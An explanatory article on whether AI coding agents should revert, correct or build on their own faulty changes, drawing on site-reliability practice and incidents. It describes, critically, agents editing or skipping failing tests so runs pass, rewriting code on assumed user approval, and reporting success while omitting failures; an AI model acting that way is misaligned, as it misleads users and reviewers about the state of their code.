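# How AI agents repair their own errors: reverting a bad change or building on it

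## The ways an agent can repair its own error

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software on a person's behalf. When an agent notices that one of its changes has broken something that worked before, it can restore the old code, fix the new code, change the rest of the program to fit the new code, or stop and ask. The choice affects how much a person has to check afterwards and how hard it is to back out later. Engineers who run large software projects face the same choice over their own mistakes, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

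Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the user's request to the model, which either requests a tool call, such as running a command, or writes a message to the user, which ends the loop. If the model requests a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the output to the text it sends the model, and queries the model again. Bolin notes that the main product is often the edited code on the user's machine rather than the final message.

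Programmers save each set of edits as a commit, with a message describing the edits. The sequence of commits is the project's history. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right one. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, separates target tests, which check whether the problem the user reported is fixed, from regression tests, which check whether what worked before still works. A regression is a failure in something that worked before. Deployment means putting a new version onto the machines that serve real users.

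Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the score usually comes from tests. In the second attempts that *FC-SWE* describes, the set-up resets the code to a clean state before giving the agent its failed patch and the test feedback, so the agent never has to choose between reverting its mistake and building on it.

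### A faster date parser and three broken callers

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a date parser, a function that reads text such as "2026-03-14" and returns a date object. A date object stores the year, month and day as separate fields, and a program can add thirty days to it. Building these objects takes time, so the agent makes the parser return the number 20260314 instead. The parser is now much faster, but three other parts of the program call it and crash because they need a date object. One works out when invoices fall due, one groups sales by month, and one writes a calendar file. The tests for all three fail. This is a self-caused breakage, which means something that worked before the agent's change and fails because of it.

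The example is invented, but similar mistakes have been documented. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched Python pull requests (proposed changes to a project) for breaking changes, which are edits that disrupt existing uses of the code, such as altered return types. In performance work, they found potential breaking changes in 4.12% of agents' file-level patches and 0.90% of humans'. Across all kinds of work, however, agents had the lower rate, at 3.45% compared with 7.40% for humans. Some of these changes may not break anything, since the detector looks only at the form of the code and also counts changes to functions that nobody else calls.

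The agent has committed its change, which touched one file. It now has five ways to respond.

| Response | Files that end up different | What a reviewer must check | What a later revert takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the commit | None | That the parser file matches its old version and the tests pass | Nothing; the parser is slow again |
| Correct the parser | The parser | That it returns the old result for every kind of input, and is still faster | Undoing one file |
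| Edit the three callers | The parser and three callers | Each caller's new date arithmetic, and whether anything else calls the parser | Undoing four files together, plus any newer code that expects a number |
| Edit the failing tests | The parser and three test files | Whether the old tests were right, and whether the callers work at all | Undoing four files; undoing the parser alone leaves the tests wrong |
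| Stop and report | The parser, still faulty | The agent's account of the fault, and then which repair to make | Undoing one file |

Reverting a faulty change, or rolling it back, restores what it altered to its earlier state. In Git, the system most programmers use to keep their code's history, the revert command records a new commit that reverses the effect of the old one, so the fast parser stays in the history for anyone who wants it. The task can continue after a revert. Philip's *Documenting community norms around reverts* presents developers of the LLVM compiler project with a draft policy that encourages them to revert a patch, investigate offline, and reapply the patch once they have fixed it.

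Correction means editing the faulty change itself and leaving the surrounding code alone. Here the agent would keep its quick way of reading the digits and build a date object from them at the end, which would lose some of the speed gain and perhaps all of it. The reviewer has more to check than after a revert, because the code is new. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 speed-up fixes that agents had written and maintainers had accepted. In 14 of them, the fix changed the program's behaviour in a way its description did not mention, on inputs its tests did not cover. One made a compiler emit a string instead of a number. The researchers picked fixes that were practical to re-run, so 14 in 30 can't be taken as the rate for agents' work in general, but it is reason enough to test the corrected parser on 29 February.

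An agent repairs by extension when it keeps the faulty change and alters callers, tests, data, settings or limits to fit it. Editing the three callers is the most defensible way to do this, but it takes more work than it seems to. Adding thirty to 20260314 gives 20260344, which is not a valid date, so the invoice code now needs its own calendar arithmetic, and the other two callers need simpler versions of it. The reviewer has to read all these edits and then look for a fourth caller, perhaps a script in someone else's project.

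Editing the tests to expect the crash, or marking them to be skipped, is also extension. The test run then passes, but the invoices still fail. If the user reverts the parser a month later, the program works again, but tests that expect a crash now fail, and skipped tests still check nothing. Even for a flaky test, one that passes and fails on the same code, an automated notice at Google ranks disabling the test last of three remedies because doing so reduces test coverage. Some research set-ups forbid test edits. In *ExecCritic* (2026), when an agent's patch fails to apply, the retry prompt starts the agent from the clean original code and forbids it to edit or create test files.

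In a handoff, the agent stops and passes the problem to a person with a report. The report must name the failure and describe the state of the code. Every turn of Bolin's loop ends with a message to the user, but a message like "I made the parser faster" is not a handoff if it leaves out three failing tests. The agent can also revert its change before handing off. For example, it can restore the old parser and then ask whether the user would accept a new return type in exchange for speed.

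These repairs change only the code. Suppose the agent had deployed the fast parser before anyone ran the tests, and the invoicing program, unable to work out due dates, treated forty customers as late and charged them a fee. Reverting the commit would protect later customers, but returning the money would take a refund. A refund is a compensating action, meaning a new action that cancels the effect of one that can't itself be undone.

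An agent's footprint is everything that differs, at the end of a task, from how it would have been without the agent. It includes the files, the fees and the refunds, as well as a leftover timing script and a package the agent installed to measure its progress. Willison (2025) also quotes a joke definition by the engineer Solomon Hykes, in which an agent is "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop". The footprint roughly measures that damage, but it also counts the wanted changes. If a colleague is editing the same project, the state without the agent differs from the state before the agent started, so choosing the baseline (the state to measure against) is a separate problem.

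### Why correction and extension need separate names

Engineers call any repair that starts from the present state fixing forward, but when they spell it out, they mostly mean correction. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017), written for Google, describes rolling forward as a new release consisting of "the original release plus the minimal code change necessary to fix the bug". Microsoft's guidance on failed deployments calls rolling forward the right choice in certain scenarios where the fix takes little effort. It lists switching off the faulty function with a setting as a separate option, which is closer to extension because it keeps the faulty code and changes what surrounds it. For that option, Microsoft says stakeholders should approve the plan and decide how long they can tolerate a degraded service. Most of this advice, for or against fixing forward, is therefore about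 a small edit to the faulty code and does not address an agent that has rewritten three callers.

After a correction, the callers still depend on a parser that returns a date object, whereas after an extension they depend on the mistake. New code will follow the same pattern, and each new function that expects a number makes the old parser harder to restore. The size of an edit is a poor guide to these effects, because a correction can run to two hundred lines, while an extension can be a single line that raises a time limit so that a newly slow program stops failing.

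Extension also makes edits depend on each other, so they can't be reverted separately. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch with three edits. One adjusts logging, another replaces an entry in a list of storage systems, and the third changes the default setting that points to that entry. The logging edit can be its own commit, which a user can later revert alone. The other two must be committed together, because the program fails to load with only one of them in place. The same is true of the number-returning parser and its rewritten callers. If the agent has also mixed unrelated tidying into the patch, the user must either lose the tidying or separate the edits by hand to get the old parser back. This is probably common, since the paper cites a finding that agents' patches on a standard benchmark were twice as large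 as human ones.

The closest estimate of how often agents extend a change comes from Qi and colleagues, who collected 1,262 performance problems that agents had fixed in public projects. They judged 46% of the fixes to be architectural, meaning that one mechanism required coordinated edits in several places. Of the architectural fixes whose edits they could examine, 31% changed an interface and then edited its callers, typically across three files and seven functions. Of all the fixes that touched tests, 30% adapted existing ones. Such edits are therefore common, but the figures don't show whether the agents were repairing errors of their own, because a finished pull request looks the same whether the agent planned the caller edits from the start or made them after tests failed. Many of the test adaptations were also harmless. OpenAI's Codex made 70 of the test adaptations, including 44 in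 a single project where it mostly regenerated files of expected output.

### Two cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the invoice code had always passed the parser a date with a trailing space, which the documentation forbids. The old parser ignored the space. A new parser rejects it but otherwise returns correct date objects. The change exposed an error that was already in the invoice code, so it is unclear whether the breakage counts as self-caused.

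In September 2019, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, reverted a commit just before a release even though it "wasn't actually buggy" (quoted in the Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*). The commit had improved how the system read and wrote data, but this exposed an old bug in an unrelated area and caused a user's upgrade to fail. Torvalds reverted it because his rule is that changes must not break users' work, regardless of who wrote the bug.

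The definition also applies to the stray space, because invoices came out right before the change and no longer do. "Faulty change" therefore has to mean the change that set off the failure, whether or not it contains a mistake. Trimming the space in the invoice code then counts as extension, even though it fixes a bug and may be the best repair. The case would be different if the monthly report had printed the wrong month for a year and now crashed. The report never printed the right month, which an agent can check by running the old parser on the same input. I would not call every such case clear, though, because somebody may have been relying on the wrong report, and Torvalds has said that bugs users depend on become features "pretty much by definition".

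The other awkward case is an extension the user would have wanted anyway. The team may have been meaning for months to store dates as numbers, and would have been glad to see the callers rewritten. Linux again has a relevant rule. Developers may change interfaces inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, if they also update all the kernel code that uses them. As Torvalds puts it, "Whoever broke something gets to fix it too". But when a kernel change breaks programs outside the kernel, he doesn't let developers answer that those programs should change.

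The user's approval does not make the rewritten callers a correction, because four files still differ, the reviewer still has to read them, and reverting them later takes just as much work. Approval can change whether the edits are a repair at all. If the user had asked for dates as numbers, updating the callers would be the rest of the task, but the user in the example asked for speed. An agent that rewrites the callers because it assumes the user would have agreed is guessing, and it could have asked instead.

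### Three positions

An agent can revert the bad change first and investigate afterwards, which is Google's stated practice for its own releases. It can instead fix forward, leaving the change in place and correcting it, on the grounds that reverting can be slow, risky or impossible and throws away good work along with the bad. Or it can hand the problem back to the user, since it may not know which effects of its actions the user objects to.

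Much of the disagreement is about facts. A revert is easy only if the earlier state can be restored, which was not possible with the forty late fees. That state must also be worth returning to, which is less obvious if a colleague has since edited the same files. The agent's own judgement may be unreliable too. Torvalds thinks that people are sometimes "a bit too bought into whatever changes they made" to revert them. If language models have a similar leaning, an agent's preference for building on its own change is weak evidence that building on it is right, and it matters whether training or better tools can remove the leaning.

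## The case for reverting first

In *Adventures in SRE-land*, Newson (2017) describes a few months at Google on a team of site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Newson attributes most problems in running systems to changes, meaning a new program or setting in the system itself or in another service it depends on. Google's standard response is "rollback first, ask questions later", according to jmmv (2018) in *dont rollback rollbacks*. Engineers there can undo a change with one command or one click. The tool prompts them for a reason and links the reversal to the original change.

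The argument for reverting first has four premises: stopping the harm matters more than finding its cause; a revert can stop the harm before anyone knows the cause; the earlier state is known to work; and a hurried fix is untested and takes the service further from that state.

### Mitigation before diagnosis

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in an outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the cause, for example by sending traffic away from the broken machines, and to keep the logs for later. Many engineers' first impulse is to find the cause, but the guidance is to "Ignore that instinct!" *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's SRE (site reliability engineering) Workbook, recommends assessing the impact first, then mitigating it (reducing the harm, even if the fault is still there), then analysing the root cause, and fixing that cause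 after the incident is over. Google reasons that customers want the errors to stop and don't care whether the engineers understand them.

Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, adds that it is very hard to make people understand a problem faster, and easier to prepare an action that helps with many different problems. Mace thinks rollback is probably the most common one. The main property of such an action is that "You don’t need to fully understand your outage to use it."

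One of the outages in the SRE Workbook shows how lacking such an action can prolong a failure. Customers in Europe could not create new clusters (groups of machines that run their programs) because a stored piece of software had become corrupted. By 9:56 a.m. the engineers had found the corrupted piece, but they wrongly blamed the outside supplier, and some of them began rebuilding Google's own programs to fetch it from elsewhere. At 10:59, with the rebuild 90% done, they discovered a second place that needed the same edit and had to start again. The bad copy was in Google's own storage, and the outage ended by 12:11 p.m., after an engineer deleted it. Google concluded in its review that rolling back to known-good copies would have ended the outage by 10:00, when the engineers knew roughly where the fault was but not what had caused it.

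Reverting requires knowing which change to undo, and that can be hard to establish. At Google, an automated system looks for the change that broke a test by running the test on versions between the last pass and the first failure. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system's findings for individual test failures are correct 99.54% of the time, but that only 77.37% of the changes it identifies actually broke a test. The second figure is lower because a change that breaks things tends to break many tests, so many correct findings point to the same few changes. Reverting every identified change would have removed roughly 20 to 130 harmless ones a day. The engineers who wrote them would then have had to debug other teams' tests, and some maintainers of core libraries had already opted out of earlier systems for this reason. Henderson and colleagues trained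 a model to predict which findings are safe to act on. With a target of less than one wrong revert a day, the model recommended reverting 55.7% of the changes that had broken tests.

People can also err by not reverting. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, includes a case in which they decided against rolling back the deployment that had triggered the problem, because they couldn't see how it would have done so.

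### The risks of a hurried fix

Hilton argues that mistakes in the code, testing or deployment are almost inevitable when someone writes a fix under pressure, for example while a manager demands to know when it will be ready and another thousand users see errors every minute. Hilton says that Google has seen hurried fixes fail, or make things worse, "any number of times". Even a fix that works may expose other hidden bugs, and it leaves the service on a version that has missed the usual testing, whereas the previous version has already run with real users.

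Fixing forward also gets slower as a service grows. josvisser, a reliability engineer who writes the newsletter Wednesday Wisdom, once worked at a well-known website where the team fixed every bad release forward. Each fix needed a new build, which on a complex site often takes more than an hour, then a deployment, which can take hours or days. If the fix contained another bug, the team repeated the process. Release day began at 9 a.m. with more than a dozen people in one room and typically ran well into the evening.

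Hilton says rollbacks have to be easy and trusted to be low-risk, so teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks should do it once for practice, while nothing is wrong. Mace also warns that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback until an outage proves otherwise. One well-known rollback, at the trading firm Knight Capital, went badly. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, say that the risk of a mitigation should be in proportion to the severity of the outage. During a 2016 YouTube outage, Google's engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, and it set off further failures. The case for reverting first therefore depends on the revert being one of the safer actions available.

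### Why asking for a rollback carries no blame

Google's policy is that "rollbacks are normal". If the team responsible for a release finds or reasonably suspects an error in it, the team rolls it back before investigating. Hilton explains that nobody treats a rollback request as an attack on the team or the bug's author. Nobody will ask why the rollback happened, provided the record describes the problem that was seen.

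Other projects have similar rules for single commits. LLVM's *Document our norms around reverts* (2021) calls it "normal and healthy" to have a patch reverted and encourages the patch's author to thank the person who reverted it. Chromium's *Breakage and Flake Policy* tells ChromiumOS developers not to feel ashamed. Newson recalls a review meeting at Google where an engineer tried to take the blame for an incident and the person in charge replied, "we don’t do that here".

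These rules exist because reverts upset people. When josvisser rolled back a release, the first rollback in the website's roughly ten years, colleagues were outraged. The release contained many engineers' work, which then had to wait a week. Some of them missed deadlines, and vice presidents got involved. The fault was in a few lines of code, and the engineers who wrote them were asleep nine time zones away. The alternative was to leave the site broken or have someone else guess at a fix. Rolling back eventually became the team's default.

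Developers who expect a revert to count against them have a reason to argue for a fix even when a revert would be better for users. Removing the blame removes that reason, though people may still be attached to their own decisions, a tendency psychologists have studied in experiments. It also lets other engineers who suspect a release ask for a rollback without first proving a colleague wrong.

### More quota for a faulty release

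The SRE Workbook describes how a Google team introduced a bug into its own product in 2017 and then kept accommodating it. The product, Google Home, is a speaker that answers voice commands. To tell its users apart, it fetches speaker recognition files from a server, which has a quota, or limit, on requests to prevent overload. The bug, in version 1.88 of the software, made devices fetch these files about 50 times as often as they should have.

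On Monday, May 22, a developer noticed that devices were fetching the files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users, and filed a bug report. A second developer connected the problem to a known bug that restarted the speech software too often. The team planned to fix that bug after version 1.88, so it asked for a temporary increase in quota and started the release again.

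The known bug caused some of the extra traffic, but it wasn't the main cause. By Wednesday, May 31, the release had reached 50% of users, and customers began reporting that their speakers answered every command with an error message. The team suspected the quota and obtained another increase, which seemed to help. On Thursday, users said the problem was gone. The release continued, although nobody knew why the devices were sending so many requests.

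It reached all users on Saturday, June 3, when few developers were at work. The devices hit the limit again, and users lost half of their requests over the weekend. On Sunday an engineer moved traffic away from one failing group of machines, but this only moved the errors to other groups. At 3:33 p.m. the development team's manager raised the quota again, and the errors stopped. The team found the bug soon after.

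Each quota increase was an extension, because it fitted the limit to the faulty version. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers resolved 5.4% of serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services by raising a configured limit, which the study describes as a short-term strategy.

The incident is not a simple argument for reverting, because extension worked as mitigation, stopping the harm on three occasions, including the last. Google's review criticises the team for resuming the release after the first quota increase instead of waiting until it knew the root cause, but doesn't criticise the increases themselves. The extra quota made the symptoms disappear, and the team took this as a reason to give the faulty version to more people. The chapter does not mention anyone proposing a rollback. On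 May 22, though, three quarters of users were still on the old version, and returning the rest to it would probably have prevented the lost weekend, even if the team had continued to blame the wrong bug.

### How long each repair takes

A small calculation shows why engineers expect reverting to be faster. Suppose a repair takes *t* minutes to try and works with probability *p*, and that each attempt is independent of the ones before. The average time to recovery, *T*, is the *t* minutes of the first attempt plus, with probability 1 − *p*, the same average wait all over again:

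*T* = *t* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so *T* = *t*/*p*.

A fix that takes 20 minutes per attempt and works 60% of the time needs 20/0.6, or about 33 minutes, on average. A revert that takes 8 minutes per attempt and works 95% of the time needs 8/0.95, or about 8.4 minutes. Even a fix that always worked would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the revert's average.

These numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If a revert fails because the database has changed since the old version ran, it will fail again. It is more cautious to try the revert once and switch to fixing if it fails. That takes 8 + 0.05 × 33.3 minutes on average, or just under 10. With these times, trying the revert first is worthwhile as long as it works more than 24% of the time, since 8 is 24% of 33.3. Uncertainty about which change caused the problem matters more. If the engineers pick the right change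 only 77% of the time, as Google's automated system does, the revert works 73% of the time and the plan takes about 17 minutes.

The model also treats a failed attempt as only lost time, although a bad fix can do new damage and a wrong revert can remove good work. It also omits what happens after a revert. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) notes in a review of repair methods that a rollback makes the software stable again but does not fix the underlying fault. Someone still has to write the 33-minute fix, so the new feature arrives about 8 minutes later than it would have without the revert. Users don't see errors in the meantime, but if they need the new feature more than they mind the errors, reverting first may not benefit them.

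Microsoft's incident records support the same conclusion as the calculation. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues examined 152 serious incidents in the Teams service for *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), which Satarin (2023) summarises. Engineers ended 22.4% of the incidents by rolling back and 7.9% by fixing code, although code bugs had caused 27%. Fixing code or settings by hand took significantly longer than rolling back. In the generative AI services that Chen and colleagues studied, rollbacks ended 15.2% of incidents and code fixes ended 7.6%.

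Some of the difference in speed is probably a selection effect. Engineers roll back when a recent change is the obvious suspect, and those incidents may be easier to resolve anyway. Engineers also don't always roll back first. *Failures and Fixes* counts five incidents in which they rolled back and seven in which they deployed a fix, though these numbers are very small.

### Which premises carry over to an agent

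The premise about knowledge applies well to agents. An agent has a record of its edits, so if it runs the tests after each one, the latest edit is the likely cause of any new failure, whereas Google's system has to search through changes by many people. An agent that makes twenty edits between test runs loses much of this advantage, but it can still revert all twenty. A revert can also work when the agent's theory about the failure is wrong, as the Google Home team's was.

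Reverting is also easier because the agent's change is recent. In *Failures and Fixes*, one engineer called a deployment "safe and easy to rollback" because it contained a single change, and said that many other commits would have made it harder. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect accumulated changes to become a serious problem for rollbacks at Google as AI systems write more of the code. If dozens of changes have followed the last good version, going back to it may also remove bug fixes and security patches. They want engineers to switch off faulty features individually and have AI write targeted fixes, which departs from the older policy. But they are worried about returning a whole service to an old version. An agent that notices its mistake two minutes after making it can usually revert it without losing anyone else's work.

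The old state is often better tested than any replacement the agent can write. The slow date parser from the earlier example had passed its tests and produced correct invoices. A corrected fast parser might pass the same tests and still behave differently on other inputs, like many of the speed-up fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran.

The harm a bad change does depends on where it is. If the agent has already deployed the parser, customers are getting wrong bills and the engineers' argument applies in full. If the change is in code that a team shares, it harms colleagues. The ChromiumOS project reverts first for this reason, and its developers consider reverting a recent commit known to be at fault so safe that the revert can skip the usual queue of tests, which saves hours. But coding agents often work on a private copy, where a broken parser only makes the user wait longer. Suppose the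 tests take five minutes, an edit takes one, and a revert takes a few seconds. With the same success rates as before, reverting takes a little over 5 minutes on average and fixing takes 10. A user might well prefer to wait five more minutes for a fast parser.

Hilton's explanation of why hurried fixes go wrong is about a frightened developer with a manager at their desk, so the argument from time pressure needs separate support for agents. An agent may have limited time or computing, but someone would have to measure whether those limits make its fixes worse. Agents can also diagnose quickly, which weakens the case for leaving diagnosis until later. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an AI agent first proposed a restart, which failed. It then found the faulty setting in under two minutes. Its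 repair reverted that setting and added a safeguard, so the fast diagnosis still led to a revert in this case.

Google limits its agents' control over such decisions. In that walkthrough, the agent picks from a fixed set of mitigations, including rollback, and an engineer has to approve the action. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note, for example, that rolling back a program is generally safe but may not be while the service is receiving new settings. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts, acts without approval only in minor incidents.

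There is some evidence that reverting helps when people work with AI. In *Introducing the DORA AI Capabilities Model*, Storer and DeBellis (2025) report, based on a survey of almost 5,000 people, that frequent use of rollback features improves the performance of teams that use AI. The survey covers people's habits rather than agents' choices, and well-run teams may be more likely to use rollbacks in the first place.

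The rule against blame is the hardest part to apply to agents. Google needed it because engineers have reputations, deadlines and colleagues who get angry. An agent has none of these, but its user or its training can still penalize a revert. If the user asked for a faster parser and the score depends on speed, restoring the slow one counts as failure, while rewriting three callers may count as success. Hilton's policy works because a team that rolls back and describes the problem has done its job. An agent is in the same position only if whoever sets the task accepts "I put the old parser back, and here is what broke" as a reasonable result.

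## The case for fixing forward

Engineers like to revert because they have already seen the old version work. Those who prefer to fix forward answer that it worked with the data, users and neighbouring programs of the time, and that restoring the old code doesn't restore them. In *You can't have a rollback button*, mcfunley takes this argument furthest, saying that web applications have no versions: "They have a current state." That state includes databases, users' browsers and caches (copies of data stored for faster access), as well as the code.

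Few engineers reject reverting altogether. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, quotes the advice "Always be rolling forward" and replies that even advocates of continuous deployment, who release small changes all the time, roll back when they find problems. mcfunley also accepts a complete rollback as a last resort.

### Data the old version cannot read

mcfunley gives a small example. A program looks for a value in its cache and asks the database only if the cache is empty. The right value is 1. A bad release puts the letter "x" in the cache, tries to read it as a number and crashes. The engineers bring back the old release, which finds the same "x" and crashes in the same way. What works is a new release that catches the error, fetches the value from the database again and overwrites the bad copy.

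In one incident in *Failures and Fixes*, an engineer correctly suspected that a new release was mishandling cached objects and began to roll it back. But the bad entries were still in the cache and made the old version look faulty too. The engineer wasn't confident enough to ignore the errors and finish the rollback, so the team deployed a fix instead.

Engineers in another incident from the same study reverted a change and emptied the cache as well, which worked. Someone who favours reverting would say that the engineer here should have done the same. Engineers can empty a cache because it holds only copies, but a database often holds the only record of what customers did, so they can't empty it.

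*Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, names a change of protocol, the form in which programs store data or send it to each other, as the most common reason a rollback isn't possible. For example, if a new version compresses the data it saves, the old version can't read that data. Even changing one number can cause problems. Suppose two servers signal to each other every five seconds and close the connection if a signal is late. If a new version signals every ten seconds, servers on the old version will close their connections to it during both rollout and rollback.

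Zhang, Yang and colleagues examined 123 failures that occurred only during upgrades of eight widely used systems in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). About two thirds happened because two versions interacted incompatibly, and 60% of those involved incompatible interaction through stored data. The researchers warn that a failed upgrade can damage stored data in ways that are hard to repair by returning to the old version. After a failed upgrade in 2014, Dropbox took around two days to fully restore its service.

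The study counts failed upgrades, so these figures don't show how often rollbacks fail. It probably also misses some failed upgrades that operators rolled back and never reported. Reports of format bugs are rare too, averaging about one a year in three popular storage systems, according to *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026). But the paper's automatic testing tool found 15 unknown format bugs in the latest stable versions, including four that lost or corrupted data, so a team may not know in advance that its two versions are incompatible.

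### A database migration, step by step

A migration changes how a database stores data. Suppose an invoicing program stores due dates as text, such as "2026-03-14", and a new version stores them as numbers, such as 20260314. The database accepts both formats.

1. At 9:00 the team converts the dates on all 10,000 invoices to numbers and deploys the new version, which reads and writes only numbers.
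2. By 11:00 customers have placed orders that add 300 invoices, all with numeric dates.
3. The team discovers that the new version charges the wrong tax, and rolls back the code.
4. The old version reads 20260314. If it insists on text, it crashes. If it treats a number as seconds counted from the start of 1970, as many programs do, it gets 23 August 1970 and sends the customer a reminder for an invoice more than 55 years overdue.
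5. A clerk corrects the address on that invoice. The old version saves the whole record again, with "1970-08-23" as the due date, and the real date is gone.
6. New invoices have text dates again, so the database now holds a mixture that neither version can read in full.

The team could also restore the database from a backup made just before 9:00. The old version would then work, but the 300 new invoices would be missing. Or the team could write a script that turns the numbers back into text. This is possible because the conversion lost no information, whereas no script could restore a column that the migration had deleted. But the script would be new code written during an outage, which people who revert first are trying to avoid. Correcting the tax calculation changes one function and leaves the dates alone.

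### Staged changes that keep rollback possible

Amazon handles such changes in two phases, called Prepare and Activate. Pokkunuri's example is a service that moves from one file format to another, but the method applies to the invoices too.

| Version | Dates it can read | Dates it writes | Can the team return to it after version 3 has run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | Text | No |
| 2 (Prepare) | Text and numbers | Text | Yes |
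| 3 (Activate) | Text and numbers | Numbers | It is the current version |

The team deploys version 2, checks that every server has it, and waits, usually for a few days. If a tax bug came with version 2, it will probably show up during the wait, when all the dates are still text and version 1 can read them. If the bug came with version 3, the team goes back to version 2, which can read everything. The team can't undo both phases together, which is why it waits between them. It also has to keep the code that reads text dates until it has rewritten every old invoice.

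Hilton recommends the same order for changing a database's structure. The team first releases a version that adds no features but can work with the new structure, then changes the database, and only then releases the features.

Amazon also tests rollbacks. Engineers install the new version on about half of the test machines, then on all of them, then roll back, checking for errors at each stage. Pokkunuri recalls a test environment that had only one server per service, so the old and new versions never ran side by side and the tests missed a fault that later appeared in production. Willison (2022) quotes a warning from a paper on DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, that a rollback may not return the software to its state before the deployment.

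Making a change safe to roll back takes an extra release and several days of waiting, but some of that work is necessary even if nobody ever rolls back. According to Microsoft Azure's documentation, when engineers upgrade machines in groups, the old and new versions run at the same time and must be able to read each other's data.

Staging does not help when a bug writes wrong values in the right format. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018) notes that some applications can't tolerate a reset to an earlier checkpoint, so engineers have to design a "corrector" that repairs the damaged state. Staging also requires waiting between phases, and a coding agent that writes and runs a whole migration in one session doesn't wait unless someone makes it stop.

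### The rollback at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty deployment. The trouble began with code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

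Knight's order router received customers' orders and split each into smaller orders for the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had last used in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code over several days, but one of them missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked.

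When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to stop it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders kept coming in, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

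Over about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC found that removing the code "worsened the problem", but did not determine how much of the loss the removal caused. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

The removal is good evidence for mcfunley's view. It restored the old code but not the old conditions, in which no customer sent flagged orders. The old code had seemed safe for years only because nothing activated it. A forward fix, copying the new code to the eighth server, would probably have stopped the runaway orders, but the staff would have had to know which server was at fault.

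Knight's revert was arguably incomplete, because Knight should have turned away flagged orders at the same time, but knowing to do that takes nearly as much knowledge of the cause as the forward fix does. The SEC made more basic criticisms, that a second person checking the deployment could have found the missed server and that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the system would have worked without any diagnosis. The advice to reduce harm before looking for the cause therefore still holds, but reverting is not always the way to reduce harm.

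### Changes that others already depend on

Suppose a payment company's program starts reading the new numeric dates on Tuesday. If the invoicing team goes back to text on Wednesday, the revert breaks that program. Reverting one part of a system can also produce a combination that nobody has tested. In one incident in *Failures and Fixes*, engineers rolled back a faulty setting, and the system failed again because the resulting settings were incompatible.

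Hilton puts much of the responsibility on the people who depend on the change. A team that wants to use another service's new feature should plan for the owners suddenly rolling it back. For example, the team could assume that any service may go back one release, and wait until the feature is one release old before relying on it.

The other reply is to revert quickly, before anyone has had time to adapt. According to the Linux kernel documentation, developers should get a fix for a severe regression into the main version within two or three days of finding the change that caused it. Torvalds's rule against breaking users' work seems to apply to late reverts too, because some users may rely on the new behaviour by then. The case for reverting therefore weakens as a released change gets older, though it hardly weakens for an agent that changed a private copy ten minutes ago.

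### Good changes in the same release

When Visser, the engineer behind Wednesday Wisdom, rolled back a whole release over a few faulty lines, everyone else's work had to wait a week. *Failures and Fixes* lists this kind of delay among the reasons engineers chose to deploy a fix instead of rolling back.

Sometimes the service has no defect. *Backstitch* (2026) describes a rollout in June 2026 in which the service's owner saw the reported response time rise by about 300% and rolled the release back. The service had not slowed down. The release included a new version of a measuring tool, which counted its own periodic calls as users' requests. Five minutes of diagnosis might have saved the release, but if the slowdown had been real, users would have had slow responses for those five minutes. The mistaken rollback mainly delayed the release.

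mcfunley's remedy for crowded releases is to reverse only the small faulty piece and ship the result as a new release. mcfunley calls this rolling forward, because the release number goes up. For the faulty change itself, though, it is a revert. *Failures and Fixes* likewise describes some deployed fixes as partial rollbacks. Much of the quarrel between the two camps is therefore about how much to revert at once, and they could often agree on reverting a single commit.

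Developers may also want to keep the good parts of the commit itself. The Linux kernel documentation still advises them always to consider reverting it and not to worry about getting a repaired version accepted later, because reviewers have already been through most of the code.

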